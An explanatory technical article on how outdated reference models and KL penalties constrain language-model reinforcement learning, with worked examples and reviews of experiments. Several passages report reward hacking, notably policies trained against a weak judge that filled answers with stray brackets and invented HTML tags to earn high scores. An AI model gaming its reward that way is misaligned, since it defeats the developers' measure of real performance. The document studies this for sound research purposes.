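# When the reference model is outdated relative to the policy it constrains

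## What a reference model is and how it becomes outdated

A reference model is a fixed language model that developers compare with a newer model, usually one they are still training. It is most often an earlier copy of the newer model. Its best-known use is in reinforcement learning, where a penalty discourages the newer model from writing text that the reference model would be unlikely to write. Developers also train new models to match older models' token probabilities, a form of distillation, and use older models to rank or filter finished outputs.

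All of these practices treat a low probability under the older model as a warning sign. It often is one, because a model in training can drift into repetitive or meaningless text that happens to score well. But the newer model may also have learned a fact, how to use a tool, or when to refuse, and the older model is an outdated reference if it lacks that knowledge and correct behaviour therefore counts as deviation.

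### The stages of training

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Pretraining sets those probabilities by training the model to predict the next token across a vast body of text. The result, called a base model, continues documents fluently but often fails to do what a user asks. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues the training on example prompts paired with good responses. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own responses, a reward function scores them, and the training algorithm raises the probability of those that scored well.

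In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues followed this sequence to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following model. They first fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with demonstrations. Labelers then ranked model outputs for 33,000 prompts, and the team used the rankings to train a reward model, a separate network that predicts which response a labeler would prefer. Finally, they ran RL against the reward model on 31,000 prompts. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

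Recent pipelines have more steps. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) describes them for the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3, an open model family. The model went through 6 trillion tokens of pretraining, 100 billion tokens of "midtraining" on a second data mix, an extension to longer texts, SFT, direct preference optimization (training on pairs of better and worse responses), and then RL on about 105,000 prompts. The RL stage uses verifiable rewards, which a program computes by, for example, matching an answer or running tests. Each stage produces a snapshot of the model that can serve as a reference for later stages.

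At each stage the model is also a policy, written π, which assigns a probability π(y|x) to every possible response y to a prompt x. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) writes this probability as a product, the probability of the first token times that of the second given the first, and so on. A response of several hundred tokens therefore has a tiny probability under any model, and the useful information is in the ratio between the probabilities that two models give it.

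### KL divergence and the penalty

The usual measure of the gap between a policy and its reference π_ref is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of the log-ratio over the policy's own responses:

KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x) · ln [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

Suppose a town elected Brandt to replace its mayor, Abbott, after the reference's training data ended. Asked who the mayor is, the reference answers "Abbott" with probability 0.99 and "Brandt" with probability 0.01. The policy, after further training that reflects the election, answers "Brandt" with probability 0.9 and "Abbott" with probability 0.1. The divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.01) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.99), or 4.05 − 0.23 = 3.82 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Two identical policies have a divergence of zero.

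The order of the two models in the formula matters, and swapping them gives 2.22 nats for the same probabilities. Training penalties normally average over the policy's responses. As Lambert explains in *Regularization*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, this makes the penalty large where the policy puts substantial probability on something to which the reference gives low probability. The penalty is much less sensitive to responses that the policy has stopped giving. *ARMOR* (2026), a study of instability in RL, describes how a policy can therefore collapse onto a few "shortcut" responses with little penalty, provided the reference also gives them reasonable probability.

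RL with a KL penalty maximizes

expected reward − β · KL(π‖π_ref)

where β sets the price of each nat. To compute it, the training program samples a response from the policy, runs both models over the same tokens and subtracts one log-probability from the other. In the example, an answer of "Brandt" has a log-ratio of ln 90, about 4.5. At β = 0.02, the default of Ouyang and colleagues, that takes 0.09 off its reward. The obsolete answer "Abbott" gains a bonus of about 0.05. Neither figure depends on which answer is true.

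Whether 0.09 is large depends on the scale of the reward, and workable values of β vary widely. For InstructGPT, human ratings were best with β between 0.01 and 0.02 and poor at both 0 and 2. *Scaling Up RL* (NVIDIA, 2025) used 0.0001 in a long run with mostly verifiable rewards. The objective has an exact solution, which multiplies the reference's probability for each response by a factor that grows with the response's reward, so a response that the reference almost never gives needs a large factor to become likely.

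### What the reference protects

The KL penalty was originally used partly to keep the model's language fluent. Ziegler and colleagues trained GPT-2 to continue stories in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style. They asked labelers to judge the style and used the KL term to keep the text coherent and on topic, because they expected a policy that maximized a sentiment score without such a constraint to write incoherently. Lambert writes that, in practice, over-optimized models repeat text, switch languages, fill their output with special characters, or write mathematics that is easy to follow but badly wrong.

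A second reason for the penalty is to keep the policy's outputs close to those the reward model saw in training. Far from those samples, a reward model's scores are unreliable, and a policy trained to maximize them tends to find outputs that are scored too high, which is called reward hacking. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used the penalty for this reason when they trained a policy to summarize Reddit posts. They also wanted the penalty to keep the policy exploring, so that it would not settle on a single type of response.

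This second reason is much weaker with a verifiable reward, because an answer-checker does not lose accuracy when a response is unusual. In the 2026 lecture *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, Lambert reports that many recipes for reasoning models dropped the penalty, and that recent recipes for tool-using agents, including GLM-5 and Kimi K3, also omit it. The RL stage of Olmo 3 has no penalty either. The penalty remains standard in RLHF with a learned reward model.

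Protecting earlier skills has weaker support than the other two purposes. Lambert cites an experiment by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal in which forgetting of old tasks closely tracked the KL divergence between the initial and the trained model (R² = 0.96). That makes divergence a good gauge of forgetting, but it does not show that penalizing divergence prevents forgetting. When Ouyang and colleagues found that their 1.3-billion-parameter model had become worse at reading-comprehension benchmarks after RL, they took the pretrained GPT model as the reference and raised β in steps to 2.0, a hundred times the default. The lost skills did not fully return, and the reward fell sharply. Mixing pretraining text into the training did restore the skills. The penalty probably fell short because it acts only on responses to the training prompts, few of which resembled the benchmarks.

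### Three kinds of gap

The mayor is an example of a fact that changed after the pretraining data ended. A reference model built from those data has no information about the change, and it usually gives high probability to the answer that used to be correct.

Other gaps come from behaviour the reference was never trained on. If a user asks whether it will rain in Lisbon tomorrow, an assistant connected to a weather service should respond with a short structured request in the exact format the service accepts. A model that has never seen the format will more likely produce a chatty guess about the season. Refusing harmful requests is another such behaviour, although a base model may already have learned it. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes a pretraining dataset of dialogues, made from harmful web pages, in which an assistant declines and explains why, so a base model trained on it has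 seen refusals before any fine-tuning.

The reference also has skills that it rarely uses, such as correcting its own mistakes. For example, a model working out how to split a restaurant bill might count the tip twice, then go back and fix the error. Base models do this occasionally. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) examined DeepSeek-V3-Base's responses to 500 mathematics problems and found a fair number with phrases such as "wait" and "verify the problem". DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained from that base model with RL, produced this kind of self-reflection more often, but the responses that contained it were not necessarily more accurate.

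For rare skills, the policy can differ from the reference at very few token positions. *Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, Alibaba, 2026) compared the next-token probabilities of Qwen2.5-32B before and after RL on competition mathematics, using a bounded, symmetric relative of KL divergence. Under DAPO, a training recipe without a KL penalty, more than 83% of token positions showed almost no change. Under the more restrictive SimpleRL, the share was above 98%. Where the models did differ, RL had mostly shifted probability among tokens that were already plausible. When the team inserted a small number of the base model's choices into the RL model's solutions, accuracy fell back to the base model's level. In the bill example, the decisive token may be the "wait" before the correction.

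### Base model or SFT snapshot

The reference model is usually the SFT model, so it already contains much of what a model learns after pretraining. Descriptions of the penalty sometimes suggest that it ties the policy to the raw base model, as it did in the 2019 summarization experiments of Ziegler and colleagues. Stiennon and colleagues used the SFT model as the reference in 2020, as did InstructGPT in its standard setup. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (Besta, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) defines the reference as a frozen baseline, usually a checkpoint taken right after SFT.

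This choice affects the three examples differently. Olmo 3's Instruct model went through SFT on about 2.2 million examples, some of which include function calls, so its SFT snapshot should assign the weather request a much higher probability than its base model does. The SFT snapshot has no more information about the new mayor than the base model does, unless one of the examples happens to mention the election. The restaurant bill depends on self-correction. Olmo 3's developers first trained a "Think" version on long reasoning, then started the Instruct version from it, using examples from which they had stripped the reasoning traces. The later of these two SFT snapshots is therefore probably the worse reference for self-correction, so a newer reference is not necessarily more up to date.

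The choice of reference model can change the measured gap a good deal. When the Qwen team applied SFT to Qwen2.5-32B, probabilities shifted at many more positions than under RL, and the shifts were spread throughout the response. A policy trained with SFT and then RL would show both kinds of change when measured from the base model, but mainly the sparse RL changes when measured from the SFT snapshot. This is an extrapolation, because the team ran SFT and RL as alternatives from the same starting point, not in sequence. *ARMOR* offers a more direct hint. It used the best policy found so far as the reference, and it reports in a footnote, without figures, that performance deteriorated rapidly when the base model was used instead.

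NVIDIA's researchers make a similar distinction in the dispute over whether to keep the KL penalty. They argue that the case for removing it applies mostly to runs that start from a base model, which must change a lot before it can reason coherently. They started from a model that could already reason at length, and a small penalty helped. But as training continued, the KL term came to dominate the loss and held back further improvement, so a good reference model delays the problem but doesn't prevent it if the run is long enough.

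"The initial model" is also ambiguous when a pipeline has several RL stages. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) documents a version of the OLMo 2 recipe with two RL stages, each with a KL coefficient of 0.01. The first stage starts from the preference-optimized model, and the second starts from the model produced by the first. If each stage uses its starting model as the reference, the KL penalty in the second stage does not penalize changes the model made in the first.

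### Stale samples and stale reward models

Two other parts of the training loop also become outdated as the policy changes. Researchers call both "stale", but both are different problems from having an outdated reference model.

Training samples go stale because training alternates between generating responses and updating the model. NVIDIA's run used each batch of responses for four updates, so by the fourth, the responses came from a policy three updates old. The algorithm corrects for this with a ratio between the current policy and π_old, the policy that wrote the responses, and limits how much that ratio can affect a single update. π_old is typically a few updates behind, whereas π_ref may date from before the run began. Refreshing π_ref does not reduce the gap between the current policy and π_old. Besta and colleagues describe asynchronous systems that generate and train at the same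 time, with a longer but bounded delay. Lambert reports that for agents that work through twenty or more turns, drift from the sampling policy has become the more pressing cause of failed runs.

A reward model becomes outdated when the policy starts to produce text unlike the samples labelers compared. Ziegler and colleagues kept collecting comparisons during RL and retrained the reward model 19 times. On Reddit summaries, labelers preferred the resulting policy 71% of the time over one whose reward model was trained only on the original model's outputs. On the simpler style tasks, the extra work made little difference. In the mayor example, an outdated reward model might wrongly lower the reward for "Brandt", whereas an outdated reference model penalizes "Brandt" even when the reward is correct.

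The method in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) retrains the reward model as the policy changes and, at each round, also replaces the reference with the previous round's policy. Because replacing the reference in effect weakens the penalty, the researchers checked whether a better-chosen β alone could explain the gains. Tuning β for ordinary RL raised the score from a "gold" reward model, their stand-in for human judgment, but the score stayed below what the full method reached.

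## How much a KL penalty charges for new behaviour

In the mayor example, the penalty reduced the reward for a correct answer by 0.09. That reduction matters if the correct answer receives only 0.05 more reward than the obsolete one, and hardly matters if it receives 1 more. Because the penalized objective has an exact solution, we can calculate whether the penalty matters for any reward, β and probability under the reference.

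### The best policy under the penalty

For a given prompt, the policy that maximizes expected reward minus β times the KL divergence is

π\*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

where r(x,y) is the reward and Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short proof. Some algebra shows that the objective for any policy π equals β · [ln Z − KL(π‖π\*)]. The first term is the same for every policy. The second is zero when π is identical to π\* and lowers the objective otherwise, so π\* is the only optimum.

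Z cancels when we compare two responses. If a new response earns Δ more than an old one, then

ln [π\*(new)/π\*(old)] = ln [π_ref(new)/π_ref(old)] + Δ/β

The log-odds of the new response rise by the reward gap divided by β. The rule also holds for groups of responses if all responses within a group earn the same reward. For example, to calculate the effect on refusals, you need only the combined probability of all the ways to refuse. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives the group version for a checker that gives 1 to correct responses and 0 to the rest.

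### Three illustrative cases

Suppose the wanted behaviour earns a reward of 1 and everything else earns 0. For illustration, assume the reference model gives a probability of 10⁻⁶ to a correctly formatted request to the weather service, 10⁻⁴ to the name of the new mayor (who was less well known this time), and 10⁻³ to refusing a harmful request.

At β = 0.1 the log-odds rise by 10, which multiplies the odds by about 22,000. At β = 0.001 they rise by 1,000.

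| Behaviour | Probability under the reference | Optimum at β = 0.1 | Optimum at β = 0.001 | Largest β that allows 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool call | 10⁻⁶ | 2% | about 100% | 0.060 |
| New fact | 10⁻⁴ | 69% | about 100% | 0.082 |
| Refusal | 10⁻³ | 96% | about 100% | 0.10 |

The tool call does badly at β = 0.1 because its penalty would exceed its reward. A policy that always made the call would be 13.8 nats from the reference, for a penalty of 1.38 against a reward of 1. The penalty would be 0.92 for always giving the new fact and 0.69 for always refusing.

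The switch from one regime to the other is abrupt. Halving β to 0.05 raises the optimal probability of the tool call from 2% to 99.8%. The reference probability has much less influence than β because only its logarithm enters the formula. The tool call starts out a thousand times less likely than the refusal, but the β at which it switches is more than half that for the refusal.

An outdated reference therefore holds back new behaviour when the reward gap divided by β is less than or close to the logarithm of the behaviour's rarity under the reference. This almost never happens with a verifiable reward of 0 or 1 and β at 0.001. With a learned reward model, the gap may be much smaller than 1. At InstructGPT's β of 0.02, which looks safe in the table, a reward model that scores the new mayor's name only 0.1 above the old one raises the log-odds by just 5, and the optimal policy gives the new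 name a probability of 1.5%.

If the reward model scores the two names equally, the optimal policy keeps them in the same proportion as the reference does, for any positive β. Dymetman shows that as β approaches zero, the optimum approaches the reference restricted to correct responses, with their relative proportions unchanged. If a checker accepts both an old and a new format for a tool call, the optimum therefore favours the old format by the same ratio as the reference does. However, a low β pulls the policy only weakly toward those proportions, so a short run may end long before the policy reaches them.

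Whether training reaches the optimum also depends on what the policy samples, because RL can only reinforce sampled responses. At eight responses per prompt, a tool call with a probability of 10⁻⁶ would appear about once in 125,000 prompts, which is more prompts than in the entire RL stage of Olmo 3. If the policy starts as a copy of the reference, it will probably never discover the call, even without the penalty. The penalty does harm when the policy has already learned the call, for instance through SFT after the reference snapshot. At β = 0.1, RL would then push the call's probability from, say, 95% down toward 2%, even though every call earned the full reward. A newer reference that already made the call would remove most of this pressure.

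Setting β too low can lose the variety in the reference model's responses. The formula assumes that the policy can represent any distribution, which a real network cannot. Dymetman argues that when the network cannot match the ideal distribution, a very low β tends to concentrate the policy on a handful of correct responses.

### Long responses and zero probabilities

The log-ratio of a response is the sum of the log-ratios of its tokens, so small differences add up. Suppose the policy writes in a new style and typically gives each token 5% more probability than the reference does. That is about 0.049 nats per token, or 24 nats over 500 tokens. At β = 0.1 the penalty is 2.4, more than twice the reward for a correct answer, even though no single token is unusual.

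*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026), a paper on RL without answer labels, proves a general version of this. If the policy deviates by at least a fixed amount at a constant share of positions, the penalty grows at least linearly with response length. This growth is useful in that setting because it heavily penalizes a model that stops reasoning in order to produce consistent answers, but the penalty is just as large when the new style is better.

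At β = 0.001, a reward gap of 1 can offset the penalty on 1,000 nats of KL divergence. That allows 2 nats per token in a 500-token answer, which is a very large shift, but only 0.05 nats per token in a 20,000-token reasoning trace. A β that is harmless for short tool calls can therefore restrict long reasoning, at least when the penalty is a sum over the whole response.

If the reference model gives a response zero probability, the optimal policy under the KL penalty does too, however high the reward, because that policy multiplies the reference probability by an exponential of the reward. Any policy that gives the response a positive probability has infinite divergence from the reference. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the closed-form optimum to show that a KL penalty keeps every option available, but this result assumes that the reference gives every option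 a nonzero probability.

Language models normally meet this assumption because the function that turns their scores into probabilities never returns an exact zero. Zeros usually come from the surrounding software. Some sampling methods keep only the most probable tokens and set the rest to zero, and *Sparse but Critical* avoided KL divergence partly because it can be undefined for such truncated distributions. The reference also has no probability for a token added to the vocabulary after it was frozen, such as a marker that opens a tool call.

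### Reverse and forward KL

The usual penalty, called reverse KL, averages over the policy's responses. Forward KL, KL(π_ref‖π), averages over the reference's responses instead. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that forward KL penalizes a model for leaving out something that the target distribution covers. With the reference as the target, forward KL penalizes new behaviour only indirectly, through the probability it takes away from old behaviour.

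For a reward of 0 or 1, *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* also gives the optimum under forward KL. If q is the reference's probability of a correct response, the best policy is correct with probability

[1 − β + √((1 − β)² + 4βq)] / 2

At β = 0.1 this is 90% in all three cases above. The tool call rises from 2% to 90% and the new fact from 69% to 90%, but the refusal falls from 96% to 90%, so the policy would fail to refuse one harmful request in ten. It is still 90% when q = 0, so zero probability under the reference no longer rules a behaviour out.

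*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives a related bound for rewards with more than two levels. Under forward KL, the probability that the policy doesn't choose the best option is at most about β divided by the reward gap between the best and next best options, however rare the best option was under the reference. The drawback is that, as β falls, this probability shrinks only in proportion to β, whereas under reverse KL it shrinks exponentially once the reward outweighs the penalty.

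Forward KL also penalises changes to behaviour that nobody wants to keep. It splits into a term for the total probability of correct responses, a term for the mix among correct responses, weighted by q, and a term for the mix among incorrect ones, weighted by 1 − q. In the tool-call example, q is one in a million, so almost all of the weight on preserving a mix goes to the proportions of different incorrect responses, which are chatty guesses about the weather.

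*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) shows that the direction of the KL penalty in RL changes which distribution is optimal. The common description of reverse KL as "mode seeking" (it settles on one type of response) and forward KL as "mass covering" (it keeps many) therefore does not transfer reliably to this setting. According to the paper's conference version, the optimal distribution tends to be concentrated under both directions when β is low and correct responses earn equal rewards.

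Experiments comparing forward and reverse KL have produced conflicting results. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) found that reverse KL worked better for training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on mathematics. It attributes this to forward KL keeping the model's output more random than is useful for mathematical reasoning.

In the other experiment, *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* trained Qwen3 models first on mathematics and then on general chat. Chat is scored so that 0 is the level before chat training and 100 is the level after chat training without a penalty. Mathematics is scored the other way round, with 100 before and 0 after. The 1.7-billion-parameter model learned chat about equally well under reverse KL (102) and forward KL (98), but kept far more of its mathematics under forward KL (73 against 26). The 4-billion-parameter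 model learned less chat under reverse KL than under forward KL (78 against 102), and its mathematics ended up worse under reverse KL than with no penalty. Forward KL thus looks better for adding a skill while keeping an old one, but neither experiment tested behaviour as rare under the reference as the tool call.

### Penalty in the reward or in the loss

The simplest estimator of the KL divergence, known as k1, is the log-ratio of sampled tokens, ln(π/π_ref). Another, k3, is π_ref/π − 1 − ln(π_ref/π), which has the same average but is never negative. Developers can subtract the estimate from the reward, as InstructGPT's did, or add it to the loss. GRPO, the RL algorithm used to train DeepSeek-R1, adds k3 to the loss.

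These choices look interchangeable because both estimators have the correct average, but they produce different updates. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, calculated how hard each variant pushes down the probability of a sampled response:

| Variant | Strength of the push | Tool call | New fact | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | ln(π/π_ref) | 13.8 | 9.2 | 6.9 |
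| k3 in the loss | 1 − π_ref/π | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| k1 in the loss | 1, whatever the reference | no average effect | no average effect | no average effect |

The last three columns show each formula's value for a policy that already gives each behaviour a probability of 95%, before multiplying by β. With k1 in the reward, the push grows without limit as the reference probability falls. With k3 in the loss, it never exceeds 1, so behaviour that is extremely rare under the reference is discouraged no more than behaviour that is moderately rare. With k1 in the loss, the pushes on different responses cancel out. When Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B this way, the run was nearly indistinguishable from one with no penalty.

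The weakness of k3 in the loss is that an outdated reference could cause occasional, very large updates toward obsolete answers. Suppose the policy has cut the probability of "Abbott" to 0.1% while the reference still gives it 99%. In the rare case that the policy samples "Abbott", k3 in the loss pushes its probability back up with a strength of 989, compared with 6.9 for k1 in the reward.

*A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) attributes this behaviour to the use of k3 in the loss, which on average minimizes forward KL at each token. GRPO's penalty is nominally reverse KL, but in practice it acts more like forward KL. For a single-token choice, its optimum in the three cases would be close to the 90% calculated above. That figure is only a guide, because GRPO also divides rewards by their spread within each group of responses, so the reward gap is not fixed at 1.

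*A Comedy of Estimators* compares KL penalties by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on competition mathematics with β between 0.05 and 1. Training collapsed with k3 in the reward and was often unstable with k1 in the loss. The other two variants were stable, and k1 in the reward did better than the gentler penalty, k3 in the loss. At β = 0.05, its scores with the Qwen model were on average 6% higher in relative terms on mathematics and 19% higher on college science questions. Raising β lowered the scores of both variants. The penalty from k1 in the reward has no upper limit, but this may have done little harm because learning mathematics seldom requires tokens that are very improbable under the base model.

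### Decisions, passages and tool output

In *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) divide a reasoning model's output into long passages of work and brief decisions to stop or try again. A passage of several hundred tokens adds several hundred terms to the penalty, while a decision adds only one. They argue that the penalty therefore constrains the passages heavily and the decisions relatively little. In the restaurant-bill example, raising the probability of "wait" from 1% to 50% adds 3.9 nats to the penalty when the policy writes it. Rewriting a 300-token explanation in a style that differs by 0.05 nats per token adds 15 nats.

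This argument assumes that the penalty is in the reward. Zhao and colleagues say that GRPO puts it there, but Liu and colleagues and *A Comedy of Estimators* both say that GRPO puts it in the loss. When the penalty is in the reward, as the equations in *A Comedy of Estimators* show, the program subtracts the total penalty for the whole response and uses the result to update every token. The token that begins a tool call is then also penalised for all the unfamiliar text around it. When the penalty is in the loss, each token's own deviation is weighed against the full reward for the response. The reward can then outweigh the small penalty on each token, even in a long response, and the 24 nats in the earlier example are never combined into a single penalty.

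Text returned by a tool should not count toward the KL penalty in either placement. The weather service's report is part of the transcript, but the policy did not write it. The probability of the whole exchange is the product of the model's probabilities for its own tokens and the service's probabilities for the report. The service's probabilities are the same whether the policy or the reference made the request, so they cancel in the log-ratio. The definition in *A Comedy of Estimators* likewise sums only over tokens that the policy samples.

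A program that adds up the log-ratios over the full transcript mistakenly includes how well each model predicts the weather report returned by the tool. A policy that has seen many such reports will usually predict them better than the reference does, and the program will count this as deviation. At 0.1 nats per token, a 300-token report adds 30 nats, or a penalty of 3 at β = 0.1. If the penalty is in the reward, this discourages the policy from calling the tool at all. Leaving the returned tokens out of the sum fixes the problem.

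### Checking the assumed probabilities

*Sparse but Critical* gives some idea of how improbable newly learned behaviour is under a base model. The Qwen team took responses from RL-trained models, found the positions where the RL and base models' predictions clearly differed, and looked up the base model's probability for the RL model's top-ranked token. With DAPO, only about 5% of these tokens had a base probability below 0.01, and with SimpleRL almost none did. More than 80% with DAPO, and more than 90% with SimpleRL, were already among the base model's top three choices.

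A probability of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁶ would therefore be exceptional for a single token in RL on reasoning tasks, but not for a whole response. A tool call of 20 tokens, each with a probability of 50%, has a total probability of about 10⁻⁶. The finding may also partly reflect how RL works, since RL can only amplify tokens that the policy samples. This limit doesn't apply to a fact or a call format that a model learned from later training data.

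The study also shows how a few changed tokens could add up to a substantial penalty. It had the base model write solutions to problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and substituted the RL model's choice where the two models differed most. With SimpleRL's choices, changing about 38 tokens per response raised accuracy from 8% to 25%. With DAPO's, changing about 280 raised it from 8% to 44%. Assuming each changed token adds one nat, the totals would be 38 and 280 nats. With the penalty in the reward and β at 0.1, 3.8 and 28 would be subtracted, far more than a correct answer earns. At β = 0.001, the penalties would be 0.04 and 0.28, so even the low setting would remove a noticeable share of the reward for DAPO's larger improvement.

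*Sparse but Critical* tested reasoning and science questions and did not measure how often base models call tools or refuse, so the probabilities for those two cases are guesses. For refusals, 10⁻³ may well be too low for a base model whose pretraining data included examples of refusing. The result is not very sensitive to such errors. With a tool-call probability of 10⁻⁶, the largest β that allows the call 95% of the time is 0.060. It would be 0.069 if the true probability were 10⁻⁵, and 0.052 if it were 10⁻⁷.

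## What a fixed reference has cost and saved in reinforcement learning

The formulas above describe the policy that training would reach with unlimited time and a correct reward. Real runs stop early and often have flawed rewards, so only experiments can show how much a fixed reference hinders training. The most controlled experiment uses long addition, where the researchers decided exactly what the reference had learned.

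### Long addition

Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025), in *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, trained a GPT-2 model with 85 million parameters to add numbers of up to N digits. The model writes out its working before it answers. For 1381 + 1328, the first line lists the digits of both numbers, adds the last pair (1 + 8) and records the carry. Each later line does the same with the digits that remain. The team then used RL to train the model on numbers one or two digits longer, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. The reference was the model from before RL, which had not been trained on numbers that long.

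The working for longer numbers is nearly the same, and the only new part is listing the extra digit. A model pretrained on three-digit numbers tends to treat 1381 as if it were shorter, either skipping a digit or closing the bracket where another comma should go. Whenever it did this, its final answer was wrong.

Vassoyan and colleagues call these positions critical tokens, and the reference is least certain there. They measured certainty as 1 − H/H_max, where H is the entropy of the next-token probabilities (how widely they are spread) and H_max is the highest possible entropy. Certainty is 1 if a single token has all the probability and 0 if every token is equally likely. Certainty at critical tokens was lower than the average elsewhere, by 0.13 with N = 7 and by 0.33 with N = 3.

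In the main experiment, the model had learned to add numbers of up to seven digits, and RL then trained it on eight-digit numbers. Before RL, it solved 99% of seven-digit sums and 49% of eight-digit sums. Under a standard KL penalty, the probability of the right choice at critical tokens often rose and then fell back to its starting value.

The strong penalty probably explains this. The team used β = 5, 250 times InstructGPT's default. If the formula for the optimal policy applies, a reward of 1 raises the log-odds of the right token by only 0.2, so a token that starts at 70% probability would settle at about 74%.

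The proposed remedy multiplies each token's log-ratio by the reference's certainty, raised to a power k:

penalty at a token = certainty^k · ln(π/π_ref)

The main run used k = 150, so a token with certainty 0.999 keeps 86% of its penalty, while one with certainty 0.87 keeps less than a billionth. The penalty effectively disappears at critical tokens and stays almost intact elsewhere. The model trained this way did significantly better on eight-digit sums, and its probability of choosing correctly at critical tokens rose and stayed high.

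The benefit was smaller in a further test of different values of k, averaged over nine random seeds. The weighted penalty was slightly better than the standard one for k between 10 and 500, but the error margins were wide. Performance began to decline at k = 1,000 and fell sharply at 10,000. At k = 10,000, even a token with a certainty of 0.999 keeps almost none of its penalty, so the drop suggests that the penalty was useful at ordinary tokens.

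The experiment used one small model and one task, and it compared the weighted penalty with a standard penalty of the same strength, not with a lower β. It therefore shows that relaxing a very heavy penalty at the right tokens helps, but a light penalty everywhere might have worked just as well.

The method also relies on the reference being uncertain where it is wrong, and Vassoyan and colleagues acknowledge that it does not deal with overconfidence. In the mayor example, suppose the reference gives the new mayor's name a probability of 10⁻⁴ and the old mayor's name almost all the rest. Its certainty is then close to 1, so the weighting barely changes the penalty on the new name. The method may work better for tool calls, because a reference that would answer a weather question with a chatty guess could begin that guess in many ways, which would lower its certainty.

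Models pretrained on more digits gave RL a more capable reference and a higher starting accuracy, but they tended to plateau. Their remaining errors were mostly copying mistakes, such as duplicated tokens. These were less systematic than errors at critical tokens and may take much longer to correct.

### Reliable and unreliable rewards

In the addition task the reward is always right, so the penalty has no reward hacking to prevent. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested the penalty with rewards of different quality. They trained two sizes of Qwen2.5-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. In one version, a program checked the answer. In the other, a small language-model judge, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, was given the problem, the correct answer and the response,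 and rated the response's correctness from 1 to 5.

They also ran RLHF with a learned reward model on AlpacaFarm, a dataset of general instructions, and measured how often GPT-4.1 nano preferred the model's response to a reference response. The last column shows results for gradient regularization, the team's alternative to the KL penalty.

| Task and reward | Model size | Before RL | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
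|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, program | 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| GSM8K, program | 1.5B | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| GSM8K, weak judge | 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| GSM8K, weak judge | 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |
| AlpacaFarm, reward model | 0.5B | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| AlpacaFarm, reward model | 1.5B | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| AlpacaFarm, reward model | 3B | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |

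With the program as the checker, the 0.5B model scored about 8 percentage points lower when trained with the KL penalty. That gap is far larger than the standard deviation across its three random seeds, which was 0.3 points without the penalty and 1.2 with it. The 1.5B model scored only half a point lower with the penalty, perhaps because it started at 37.5% and had less to learn.

With the weak judge, the 1.5B model reached 55.5% with the penalty but fell to 1.9% without it, far below where it began. The team found that reward hacking in these experiments produced responses full of unnecessary brackets and invented HTML tags, which the judge rated highly even though it was given the correct answer. The penalty's benefit for the 0.5B model is less certain because the 3.5-point gain is about the size of the variation between seeds.

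How much a fixed reference holds back useful learning depends on how far developers can trust the reward. The penalty for a response depends only on its probability under the two models, so a string of stray brackets and a useful new format are penalized equally if they are equally improbable under the reference. Most of what the penalty holds back is real improvement when the reward is reliable, but much of it is reward hacking when the reward is unreliable. An outdated reference can still protect against reward hacking, since even an old model gives stray brackets a low probability.

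A better-tuned KL penalty would probably have reduced the 8-point loss. The team took β = 0.05 from their RLHF experiments and did not tune it for GSM8K. They tried two learning rates for the runs without a penalty and for those with gradient regularization, but list only one for the KL runs.

The optimal policy under the penalty would have been more accurate. A correct answer earned up to 2 points, so at β = 0.05 the log-odds would rise by 40, enough to take a success rate of 3% to almost 100%. The team put the penalty in the loss, where the optimum resembles that of forward KL. That would cause a shortfall of at most about 2.5% for any single choice, although shortfalls can add up over a long solution. Slower learning more likely explains the low accuracy, and Ackermann and colleagues note that KL penalties slow training in practice. The 0.5B model's starting score of 3% may also mean that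 it had to learn an unfamiliar answer format, and the penalty discourages such new behaviour.

AlpacaFarm is a fairer test of the KL penalty because the team tuned β for each model size. The penalty helped at all three sizes, and without it RL barely improved the two smaller models.

### Regularizing the gradient instead

Gradient regularization needs no reference model. It penalizes the size of the policy gradient, which describes how the reward would change if the model's parameters changed slightly. This steers training toward flat regions, where small parameter changes barely affect the reward.

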